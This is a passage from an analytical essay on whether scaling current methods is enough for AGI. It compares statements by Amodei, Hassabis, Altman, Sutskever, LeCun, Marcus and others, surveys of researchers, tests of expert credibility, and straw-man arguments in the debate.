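His organisation has taken a similar line. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, assumes that AI will go on developing within the current paradigm, which it takes to include new algorithms as well as more compute and data. It finds no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human level. This is a planning assumption, and a safety team could sensibly adopt it even if it had only a 50% chance of being true, because AGI built by familiar methods would leave the least time to prepare. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that by September 2026 Google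 DeepMind was saying that AGI is close, but a laboratory can expect AGI soon and still expect to need a new idea first.

In 2020 Gwern guessed that Hassabis thought people would have to invent AGI one module at a time. Hassabis's later comments in a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published, partly support this. He said that probably his only scientific surprise in fifteen years was how well transformers handled language, which they could learn from the internet without acting in the world. Amodei expected scaling to work before most people did, whereas Hassabis started out more doubtful and has moved towards that view.

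### Altman

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is harder to place because his statements support different views. In November 2023, a student at Cambridge asked him whether scaling language models further would lead to AGI. "I think we need another breakthrough," he answered, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*. He expected language models to progress a good deal further, but doubted that training on human text would produce a system able to discover new physics, which he thought superintelligence had to do. He allowed that the missing abilities might emerge "if you push that super far", but then ruled this out "within reason". So he doubted that scaling would be enough at any size a company could pay for, but left open whether an absurd amount of compute might be.

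Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, soon took Altman's remark to mean that deep learning was hitting a wall. Yann LeCun, another critic and then Meta's chief AI scientist, took it to mean that scaling language models was bringing diminishing returns. Altman had said neither, and had called the peak of the present hill "still pretty far away", which is the continuation claim.

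Altman's essays of the next two years sound much more confident. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he wrote that deep learning "got predictably better with scale" and that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, as quoted in Lockwood's notes of the same title. Three thousand days is a little over eight years. But he also wrote that "we will solve the remaining problems", as Windows Central reported, which implies that he didn't think scale alone was enough.

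In January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI. A month later, he wrote in *Three Observations* that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). His first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each tenfold increase in spending raises intelligence by the same amount. That supports the continuation claim, but the sufficiency claim depends on how many such increases it would take to get from current models to AGI, and Altman doesn't say.

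By September 2025 Altman was suggesting to the physicist David Deutsch that models like GPT might solve quantum gravity within a few years, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. In 2023 he had thought language models couldn't discover new physics. He may have changed his mind, or he may have counted RL for reasoning, which OpenAI released in between, as the breakthrough he had been waiting for. The second explanation would make his statements consistent, though there is no sign that he has given it himself.

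His most relevant later remark comes from a talk in early 2026, quoted in Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. Altman said he would bet that there is "another new architecture to find" with as big a gain over the transformer as the transformer had over LSTMs. Marcus's headline overstates this. In the words Marcus quotes, Altman predicted that a better architecture exists and recommended looking for it with AI's help, but he didn't say that AGI requires it. Someone could believe that a much more efficient architecture exists and still expect to reach AGI with transformers.

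Marcus contrasts the remark with the January 2025 essay, but he drops the word "confident" when quoting the essay, which makes Altman seem to claim knowledge outright. The contrast is weaker with the word restored. On balance, Altman probably belongs with the breakthrough version or close to it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, called for laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes. They evidently think such systems are within reach, but their proposal leaves open what it will take to build them.

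### Sutskever

Sutskever's change of view matters more than most because he helped make the case for scaling. He worked on the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and was OpenAI's chief scientist while it built the GPT models. In March 2023 he told Patel he disputed the claim that next-token prediction can't surpass human performance.

In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling*, from November 2025, Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, in which people tinkered and looked for interesting results, and roughly 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. With pretraining data running out and compute already enormous, he says, the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He denies that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

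Some listeners took this to mean that progress was about to stop. Sutskever corrected them on X, writing that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. He thus explicitly accepts the continuation claim and rejects the sufficiency claim, which few people in this debate have done.

He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person does was five to twenty years away. He wouldn't describe the missing ingredient, except to say that it involves how badly models generalise, so it isn't clear whether he would add it to a large language model or start with something else. He seems to hold the breakthrough version, since he praises what scaling achieved and insists on keeping the big computers. He hasn't really recanted, since he says scaling was the right thing to do for about five years.

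### LeCun, Marcus, Chollet and Sutton

LeCun told the news agency AFP in February 2025 that merely scaling up language models won't produce human-level AI, as Fortune reported. Sutskever would agree with that remark, and Hassabis sometimes would too, but LeCun differs from them in the alternative he proposes. He keeps deep learning but wants different architectures and training goals, similar to those of his own design, JEPA, which learns to predict an abstract description of what comes next instead of the exact words or pixels. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds such systems. In the Kantrowitz interview, Hassabis named LeCun as the person who thinks large models are a dead end, a view that counts as rejection.

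Marcus also rejects scaling as the route. He writes that he has argued in his newsletter from the beginning that scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, "and it hasn't". The lack of AGI so far is weak evidence against scaling, because nobody has tried the amounts of compute that supporters have in mind, and most supporters give dates that haven't arrived. Marcus has long argued for hybrids that join neural networks to explicit symbols and rules. Hassabis is interested in them too. He told Kantrowitz that he is very interested in hybrid systems, sometimes called neuro-symbolic, and gave AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, as examples. The two disagree about how much of the final system the language model will make up.

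In his 2026 post, Marcus lists Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun among those who no longer support scaling. But LeCun never supported it, and within weeks Hassabis was giving even odds that incremental work would be enough, so not all the movement among insiders has been away from scaling.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, told Patel in June 2024 that language models were an off-ramp on the way to AGI. He argued that they retrieved stored patterns and couldn't put together a new solution on the spot. Models that reason at length did much better on his puzzles than he had expected of language models, and in 2025 he cut his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five. He still favors a different approach, and his company, Ndea, works on program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that solves the problem. He might now accept a large language model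 as one part of the solution, so he falls somewhere between rejection and the breakthrough version.

Sutton's position surprises people who know him only from *The Bitter Lesson*. Patel calls him "very non-LLM-pilled". In a conversation with Patel in September 2025, Sutton said that language models learn to imitate what people say and have no goal in the world that would let them check whether they are right. He wants agents that learn continually from the results of their own actions. This fits the essay's argument against building in human knowledge, since a model trained on trillions of words that people wrote has a great deal of it built in. Sutton granted that language models use computation on a huge scale, but he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of his lesson.

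When Patel questioned Amodei about training models to use office programs, he paraphrased Sutton as arguing that a system that needs such training lacks the core of human learning, so developers are scaling the wrong thing. Patel said he didn't know whether Sutton would put it that way, so this shouldn't count as Sutton's own statement.

The table places each person by the latest statement that bears on whether scale is enough.

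| Person | Date | Version | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February 2026 | Recipe | Little, since he reports the same hypothesis since 2017 |
| Kaplan | 2025 | Incremental, perhaps recipe | Says more about continuation than sufficiency |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Incremental | "Unhobbling" could hide a breakthrough |
| Liang | July 2024 | Incremental | Old statement, mostly about efficiency |
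| Hassabis | April 2026 | Even odds on incremental and breakthrough | High standard for AGI, shifting forecasts |
| Altman | Early 2026 | Breakthrough, perhaps incremental | Expects a new architecture without saying AGI needs it |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | Breakthrough | Hasn't described the missing ingredient |
| Chollet | 2025 | Between breakthrough and rejection | Impressed by reasoning models |
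| LeCun | February 2025 | Rejection | Little |
| Marcus | 2026 | Rejection | A hybrid might keep a large language model |
| Sutton | September 2025 | Rejection | Little |

None of the researchers in this section holds the literal version, that scaling alone leads to AGI. Among prominent researchers, Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, came closest in a 2022 post.

### Two forecasts from November 2026

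People who follow the field closely also disagree about timing, and their forecasts can be mistaken for views about scale. Patel had long been one of the more cautious commentators. He writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

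This is a large change, but Patel has not adopted the view that scaling alone leads to AGI. He argues that AI has advanced very fast where answers can be checked, that AI research may be next, and that automating it would squeeze many years of progress into one. As evidence that AI is already speeding up this research, he cites METR, an independent evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic. If he is right, the systems might well discover a new paradigm on the way, and then his forecast would come true even if the breakthrough version is correct. The forecast assumes that models can produce good research ideas, and their poor results in Epoch AI's October test are a reason to doubt the shorter end of his range.

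Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Yet he predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed, so he evidently accepts the continuation claim. The two men agreed that their probabilities weren't very far apart, but neither probability measures how much scale will contribute.

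### What each side stands to gain

Laboratory heads raise money on the belief that scale works. Fortune points out that forecasts like Altman's and Amodei's help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and power. Hassabis said at Stanford that some of his peers are "way too certain" and that some of the messaging may have ulterior motives, such as raising money. He told Kantrowitz that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term, and wondered why companies that claim AGI is imminent would advertise.

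Hassabis's stated view, however, is also the one most favorable to his employer. In the same interview, he described Google DeepMind's many strong researchers as an advantage, because the company can pursue scaling and new ideas together. If AGI needs one or two more inventions on the level of the transformer, investors should prefer a laboratory with a record of making them.

The spending is weaker evidence of belief than it looks. Sutskever told Patel that companies love scaling because it is a very low-risk way to invest. A company that buys more data and compute knows it will get something for the money, whereas one that asks its researchers to find something new may get nothing. A board could therefore approve a huge data centre if it believed only the continuation claim, because a better product would repay the cost whether or not it became AGI.

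Sutskever's change of view also suits his business. Safe Superintelligence has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). That is a lot for a company without a product, but far less than its largest rivals have to spend, so he has to persuade investors that ideas matter more than size. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that the company gained access to Nvidia's newest computing platform in July 2026. This is consistent with his view, because he had always said that the new age of research would need big computers.

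The critics have interests in the outcome too. LeCun and Chollet run companies that will be worth much more if language models disappoint, and Marcus has his reputation at stake. Altman ridiculed his 2022 critique of scaling, and Marcus begins his post about Altman's supposed concession by recalling the insult. In the same post, he counts a delayed model at Meta and Elon Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right" as signs that insiders are losing faith in scaling, but both could just as well be signs of bad management.

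Motives help somewhat in deciding how much weight to give a statement, though they can't settle who is right. LeCun was working for Meta, which was spending heavily on language models, when he told AFP that scaling them wouldn't reach human level. Chollet shortened his forecast although his reputation rested partly on doubting language models. Altman told the Cambridge students that another breakthrough was needed, even though his company's main product was a language model. That remark went against his interests less than it seems, because he called finding the missing piece OpenAI's next quest, which is also a reason to fund OpenAI. Amodei dates his hypothesis to 2017, about four years before Anthropic existed, so the company's need for capital can't explain why he first believed it, although it may affect how confidently he says so now.

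## What surveys show, and who counts as a credible expert

Eleven well-known people are a poor sample of a field with many thousands of researchers. Surveys reach more of them, and two have included fairly direct questions about scaling. One surveyed language researchers in 2022, and the other, published in March 2025, surveyed AI researchers in general. In both, most respondents doubted that scaling existing methods would be enough.

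### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran the 2025 survey (AAAI, 2025). Its president, Francesca Rossi, chose 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the future of the field. AAAI also invited its whole community to answer questions on the report's 17 topics, and 475 people took part. Some 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a corporate research laboratory. About a fifth were students, and 53 per cent were in North America.

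According to AAAI's summary of the answers, 76 per cent of respondents rated "scaling up current AI approaches" as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The summary doesn't define a current approach or specify how much scaling respondents should imagine.

If all 475 respondents had answered, the other 24 per cent would be about 114 people. The real number is probably much smaller, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). The published percentages for ethics mostly fit a total of 160 people, about a third of the sample (49.38 per cent, for example, is 79 out of 160). The summary gives no response count for AGI. If between 31 and 55 per cent of respondents answered the AGI questions, that would be 147 to 261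 people, and the other 24 per cent would be 35 to 63 people.

Some of them may have been unsure about scaling rather than convinced by it. Somebody who gave scaling a one-in-five chance could fairly have answered "unlikely". The people who volunteered for the AGI questions may also have had stronger opinions than those who skipped them. AAAI warns about this kind of self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI.

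The question comes closest to testing the literal version, as of early 2025. RL for reasoning was a current approach by then, so a respondent who believed the recipe version could include it and disagree with the majority. A supporter of the incremental version could expect steady engineering to produce AGI within ten years and still say that scaling up 2025 methods was unlikely to, because later routine improvements weren't yet current approaches. Sutskever and LeCun would presumably both have joined the majority, although Sutskever would keep the big models and LeCun wouldn't. AAAI interprets the result as suggesting doubts about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient, but a respondent could think today's methods need improving without thinking AGI requires a new paradigm.

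Another answer suggests that many respondents did want something quite different. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8 per cent thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, like the rules in the hybrids Marcus favours. This makes the 76 per cent less surprising. Few people at the large laboratories would agree, which suggests that AAAI's respondents differ a good deal from the people who train language models.

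### How the press reported it

Several news outlets reported the survey as if it had asked about large language models rather than existing AI systems in general. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76 per cent of the 475 researchers doubted that scaling large language models would lead to AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* makes the same error in its headline, although the article itself correctly refers to existing AI systems. The AFP story that Fortune carried presented the survey as support for LeCun's remark about language models.

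AFP's inference is sound for the majority. Language models are one of several current approaches, so anyone who thinks that scaling up all of them is unlikely to reach AGI should think the same of language models alone. The inference doesn't work for the minority, because a respondent might have had high hopes for robots that learn by trial and error and none for language models. Support for scaling language models could therefore be lower than 24 per cent.

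Other reports made the answers sound firmer than they were. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that the 76 per cent said scaling "will not be sufficient", which turns a judgement of probability into a flat prediction. Futurism's *Tip the Scales* kept AAAI's wording but called the result a resounding rebuff to the industry. The answers don't support "wrong path" or "dead end", because someone who holds the breakthrough version thinks current methods are on the right path but will stop short of AGI.

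Live Science also wrote that 79 per cent of the survey's respondents thought perceptions of AI don't match reality. But only 36 per cent of respondents answered that set of questions, according to *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the AAAI report chapter that the roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired. So the 79 per cent is about 135 people, or 28 per cent of the whole sample. The chapter interprets their answer as a complaint about hype, and their other answers mostly support that, but people who thought the public underrates AI would have given the same answer.

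Henry Kautz, who chaired the report's chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perception runs a year or two behind the technology. If he was right, many respondents were judging the models of 2023. Live Science reported that some respondents blamed obstacles to scaling for the delay of GPT-5, which OpenAI released later that year.

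### The 2022 survey of language researchers

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT was released, so its results are dated. They cover only people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met this criterion, about 5 per cent of the 6,323 researchers who qualified.

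They recruited respondents through a professional mailing list, a conference, Slack and Twitter, wrote personally to 568 senior authors, and promised to donate $10 to charity for each response. Americans were overrepresented, making up 58 per cent of respondents but 35 per cent of the professional association's members. China was underrepresented, with 3 per cent of respondents and 9 per cent of members.

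Respondents were asked whether they agreed that, given the compute and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve any important problem in NLP for practical purposes. Of those who took a side, 17 per cent agreed, which is at most 56 people.

This statement is the literal version of the scaling claim, with 2022 methods and a very generous budget, but it concerns language problems and doesn't mention AGI. It is also hard to satisfy, because a single unsolved problem would make it false. Separately, 57 per cent agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI. Many of these researchers evidently thought that scaling was producing progress but would not be enough by itself.

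Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what percentage of their peers would agree with each statement. The average guess for the statement on scaling was 47 per cent, nearly three times the true figure and the largest error in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of scaling at the time may not have reflected what the research community believed. Over a third of respondents had found the survey through Twitter, where a few enthusiasts can easily make a view seem more common than it is.

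The 47 per cent average doesn't necessarily mean that many respondents believed half the field held this view, though. Respondents picked one of five bands, from 0–20 per cent up to 80–100, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints. People choosing bands at random would average 50 per cent, and guesses on this question varied widely, so respondents may mostly have had no idea how common the view was. Across the whole survey, respondents who were completely confident in their guesses were less accurate than those who were only slightly confident, missing by 20.9 points on average compared with 18.5.

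A researcher's impression that everybody believes in scaling, or that nobody serious does, is poor evidence of what colleagues think, even if the researcher has published in the field for years. In 2022 researchers overestimated support for scaling, and they could be underestimating it now. The difference between the earlier 17 per cent and the AAAI survey's 24 per cent doesn't measure a trend, because the two surveys used different questions and sampled different groups.

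### Surveys since then

No survey from late 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the AAAI question. The closest surveys are about when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026 for a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

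The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. An expert might choose 2050 because they expect scaling to work slowly or because they expect a breakthrough in the 2040s, so we can't tell from the date alone which view they hold. The panel also considered which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Those answers could have helped distinguish the two views, but the institute's published highlights omit them.

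Small changes in a question can also change the answers a lot. Sarma and colleagues describe a large 2023 survey of AI authors in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median date for full automation of labour was 2116. Employers take time to adopt what works, which explains some of the 69-year gap, but probably not all of it. AAAI asked its respondents about AGI and scaling in a single question, so they had two vague terms to interpret.

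Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports a 2026 survey in which 46 per cent of 350 foreign policy experts expected the ability to build frontier AI to stay with a few actors until 2035, while 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens. Scaling comes up only in the interpretation, where Brandt and Segal suggest that the first group probably expects scaling laws to hold and the second expects breakthroughs that make AI cheaper. This is a guess about the reasons of respondents who specialise in foreign policy, and someone could also expect frontier AI to spread because of espionage or open-weight models.

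### Four tests of expertise

The 2025 survey contradicts the claim that most AI researchers think scaling current approaches will be enough for AGI. It is harder to use against the claim that no *credible* expert thinks so, because that claim depends on who counts as credible. At least four tests of credibility are reasonable, and they select very different people.

| Test | Admits | Leaves out |
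|---|---|---|
| Publications | Amodei, Kaplan, Hassabis, Sutskever, LeCun, Sutton | Altman, Gwern |
| Work on the largest models | Amodei, Kaplan, Hassabis, Sutskever | Marcus, Sutton, Gwern, most academics |
| Forecasting record | Superforecasters, perhaps Gwern | Nearly everyone else, for want of a scored record |
| Independence from commercial interest | Many academics, Gwern | Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Sutskever, LeCun, Chollet |

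Publications are the easiest credential to check, but the threshold can be set almost anywhere. Michael and colleagues set it at two papers in three years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent a poll in 2016 to 193 people, all of them Fellows, a title it gives for significant work, usually over at least ten years. It opened its 2025 survey to the whole community, including students. A high threshold selects people who know the field's history, but a distinguished career in automated planning teaches little about what happens when a training run gets ten times larger. A publication test also excludes Gwern, who wrote the best-known statement of the strong scaling hypothesis without belonging to any laboratory.

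People who work on the largest models see the results of scaling, often months before anyone else. Amodei's case that RL scales rests partly on results Anthropic hasn't published. If Kautz is right about the lag in perception, this early access is a serious advantage. But belief in scaling also affects who takes these jobs. A researcher who thinks language models are a dead end has little reason to spend years enlarging them, and can leave to try something else, as LeCun did. Agreement within a lab therefore reflects who joined and stayed, as well as what they have seen.

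A forecasting record would be the fairest test of an expert's credibility, but too few people have one. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to calibrate anybody, and no forecast of when AGI will arrive can have been proved right yet. Shorter-term forecasts can be scored, but they mostly test the continuation claim. In the 2026 panel, for example, experts and superforecasters predicted METR's measure of the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and they expected about three and a half hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. Most of the progress they expected in eight months had come in under three weeks. This is evidence that they underestimated the pace of progress,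 but it doesn't show whether the trend leads to AGI.

Laboratory heads are raising money on their predictions, which is an obvious reason to want independent forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but they also count leaders of frontier laboratories among the "credible forecasters" who expect AGI within one to four years. These positions are compatible, because one can want outsiders to check an insider's forecast and still take the insider seriously.

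Requiring individual experts to be independent would exclude too many people. It would rule out nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model, as well as critics whose companies would gain if language models failed. AAAI's own panel had members from IBM, Microsoft and Sony. Academics are not entirely disinterested either. In the chapter on perception, 74 per cent of respondents said that hype drives the directions of AI research, and some of them presumably work on the topics that lost out.

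Almost no experts on either side pass all four tests, because the people with the most direct knowledge of large models usually have the most money at stake. No choice of test is likely to produce agreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Expertise and agreement

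In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, an argument about scaling easily turned into one about credentials. One writer asserted that most AI experts doubt that scaling up language models could lead to AGI. Another replied that this was probably untrue, asked for a source, and guessed that many of the people in it wouldn't count as experts. The first writer cited the AAAI survey and LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The second answered that LeCun is unusual among people who work on language models, and that most AI researchers with a Turing Award, and most chief scientists at laboratories, are far more optimistic, giving Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sutskever, Kaplan and John Schulman as examples.

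Guessing about the source was a mistake because it discounted the evidence before anyone had seen it. The later reply was much better because it named a group that outsiders can identify without first asking what its members think. The group includes LeCun, so a sceptic can count as a credible expert. But the reply still doesn't establish the sufficiency claim, because being more optimistic than LeCun about language models is compatible with every version of the claim except rejection. Sutskever, one of the five examples, said in November 2025 that something important would still be missing.

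The first writer also complained that believers in short timelines form an echo chamber that ridicules informed critics and moves on. That may well be true of some of them, but it only explains why people might hold a belief for bad reasons. A believer can say much the same about academics who reassure one another that the labs are selling hype.

Either side can make its claim impossible to refute by defining a credible expert as someone who agrees with it. If everyone who believes that scaling is enough is dismissed as naive or as having something to sell, then no credible expert believes it, whatever Amodei or anyone else has published. Doubters can likewise be dismissed as out of date, which excludes 76 per cent of AAAI's respondents and leaves only experts who believe it. Neither claim would then provide any information about AI, or even about what researchers think, because no survey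 or interview could contradict it.

To avoid this, a person has to choose the test of expertise before looking at anyone's answers and then apply it to both sides. One check is whether someone would stop counting as an expert if they changed their mind. Sutskever had already worked on the GPT models when he defended next-token prediction in 2023. In 2025 he said the age of scaling was over, and Marcus now cites him against scaling. Anyone who accepts Sutskever as an expert because of his work on the GPT models has to accept that he was one in 2023 as well.

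## Whether the claim that no credible expert believes it attacks a straw man

A critic who judges expertise fairly and finds no expert who believes the scaling hypothesis can still mislead people by asking about a version its supporters don't hold. Philosophers call this attacking a straw man and distinguish several ways of doing it.

### Distortion, the weak man and the hollow man

In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), Talisse and Aikin distinguished the familiar fault of distortion, in which a critic misstates an opponent's argument to make it easier to refute, from what is now often called the weak man. In the weak man, the critic may quote accurately but picks a weak opponent and treats that person as typical. Brian Ribeiro explains in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) that this misrepresents the overall state of a debate. In 2011, Scott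 Aikin and John Casey added the hollow man, in which the critic invents a silly position and attributes it to a vague group. The phrase "some say" is a common sign of it.

Aikin and Casey give examples of distortion and of a weak man in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014). In the example of distortion, somebody suggests that an association of philosophers change its expensive and stressful job interviews, and a colleague objects to abandoning the system completely. In the example of a weak man, a critic of the local food movement refutes one of its arguments, about fuel saved on transport, and dismisses the whole movement.

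They don't think these tactics are always wrong. Many people may accept a bad argument, and refuting it can make a better discussion possible. The fault lies in using them to end a discussion too early and to suggest that the opponent isn't competent to take part. By that standard, "no credible expert believes it" is risky to say, because if it is false, the speaker has wrongly told people that the question is closed and that anyone who disagrees lacks credibility. Someone who says that scaling has almost no chance of working does neither, even if they are mistaken.

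### What critics have written

Outright claims that no serious expert thinks scaling is enough are hard to find in print, and the closest examples come from comment threads. One commenter agreed that language models had brought AGI no nearer and added, "I don't think many serious people disagree with it." A reader of Marcus's newsletter wrote that there was "no way" the architecture of language models would bring about AGI, and called this "a foregone conclusion".

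Critics who publish under their own names are usually more careful. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI", but they described the view they rejected as popular. In *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) challenge "the dogma that purely scaling a single model is sufficient", which implies that some people believe it. A Live Science headline came closer to the strong claim with "scientists agree", though the survey behind it had found 76 per cent agreement. A set of personal research notes, *The scaling hypothesis: evidence for and against*, directly contradicts the strong claim by listing strong scaling, weak scaling and opposition to scaling as positions "each held by serious people".

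A supporter of scaling who treats "no credible expert believes it" as the critics' main argument is therefore also attacking a weak man, because most published critics argue that scaling won't work. Citing an expert who thinks it will doesn't answer their argument.

### How the argument changes its subject

In its strong form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The scaling hypothesis says that size alone is enough for AGI.
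2. No credible expert believes that size alone is enough for AGI.
3. Therefore the scaling hypothesis has no credible defenders.

This argument is valid if "the scaling hypothesis" means the literal version throughout. The second premise is then close to true, since none of the best-known researchers holds that version. Alex Dimakis, a machine-learning professor, came near it in May 2022, but The Next Web reported that what he thought possible "from scale and existing methods alone" was "human level intelligence at the short timescale". This is far less than AGI, since an AI would show it by passing a ten-minute Turing test with an expert judge. Some less prominent researchers may believe the literal version, because 17 per cent of those who took a side in the 2022 survey of language researchers agreed with something like it.

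The argument fails when the critic uses its conclusion against Gwern or Amodei. Their hypothesis requires more than size, so the first premise misdescribes it. If the critic corrects the first premise and changes the second to match, the second becomes false, because Amodei believes the recipe version. The argument seems to work against him only if the critic switches from one version to the other partway through.

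The claim that no credible expert believes scaling alone leads to AGI is close to true only for the literal version of the idea. Kaplan appears to hold the incremental version, and Hassabis has given it even odds. Sutskever seems to hold the breakthrough version, and many of the critics' allies could accept it.

Liao and colleagues make a similar switch. The dogma they attack is *purely* scaling a single model. As an example, they quote the paper on Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system, which says that a generally capable agent "can be obtained through scaling data, compute and model parameters". But the quotation goes on to require an ever broader range of training data, so it states the recipe version.

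Their mathematics also sets up an easy opponent. They compare one large model with a team of specialists and a router that sends each problem to the right one. With N training examples, they take the errors to be roughly

single model: N^(-1/D)  
team: K × N^(-1/d)

where D is the number of dimensions in the whole input, K is the number of specialists, and d is the number of dimensions in the most complex single task. Suppose D is 100 and d is 10. To halve its error, the team needs about 1,000 times as many examples, while the single model needs about 10^30 times as many.

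The single model does badly because the calculation assumes it can't use any structure in the data, while each specialist is given the structure of its own task from the start. Real language models evidently do find structure. In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, the penalty for too little text halves when the amount of text increases about 12 times. Teams of agents may well turn out better than single models, but this calculation compares them with a kind of learner that nobody proposes to scale.

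### De Freitas and Marcus

The best-known attack on the scaling hypothesis began with a Twitter thread. In May 2022, DeepMind announced Gato, a system that could perform hundreds of tasks, from controlling a robot arm to writing poetry. A columnist at The Next Web compared it to a games console that stores 600 games, and did not consider it a step towards AGI. Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, replied, "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

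In the same post, he listed what remained to be done. The table sets each item against the literal version.

| Item | What it asks for | Does the literal version allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger | More parameters | Yes |
| Safer | Less harmful behaviour | Has little to do with reaching AGI |
| Compute efficient | The same results from fewer operations | Only if the design stays the same |
| Faster at sampling | Quicker output | Yes, on the same condition |
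| Smarter memory | Better storage and use of information | No, if it needs a new architecture |
| More modalities | More kinds of input and output, such as sound or video | No |
| Innovative data | New kinds of training data | No |
| On/offline | Probably learning from live experience as well as from stored records | No, if it changes the objective |

In his next post, he wrote that "solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI". As an example of research still needed, he named S4, a network design that handles long sequences without the transformer's self-attention, so he was recommending work on a different architecture. He thought philosophy about symbols was unnecessary because large networks can create and use symbols without help. He agreed with Sutskever and with Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, whose lesson he welcomed and said he had learned from Geoffrey Hinton a decade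 earlier.

When de Freitas wrote "it's all about scale now", he used "scale" to mean all the engineering that large networks need. The columnist called the line a "pretty hard-to-misinterpret statement", but people who read only that line will misinterpret it. His view fits the recipe version or the incremental version. It was still bold, because he thought that all the remaining problems were engineering problems of this kind and that solving them would be enough for AGI.

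Marcus answered at once in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, the first post of his newsletter. He named the hypothesis "Scaling-Uber-Alles", or scaling above everything, but admitted that the name "is not entirely fair", because de Freitas "knows full well" that making models bigger isn't enough. He also quoted the list and complained that nothing on it, except perhaps smarter memory, came from psychology, linguistics or philosophy. He was right about the list, and this was the two men's real disagreement.

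Marcus's evidence was less relevant to de Freitas's position. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could draw an astronaut on a horse but failed when asked for a red cube on top of a blue one. Marcus argued that such errors had persisted since the 1980s while parameter counts grew from millions to trillions. This is evidence against the literal claim that scale alone is enough, but it is little evidence about whether better memory and new kinds of data would help, because most of the work on de Freitas's list had yet to be done.

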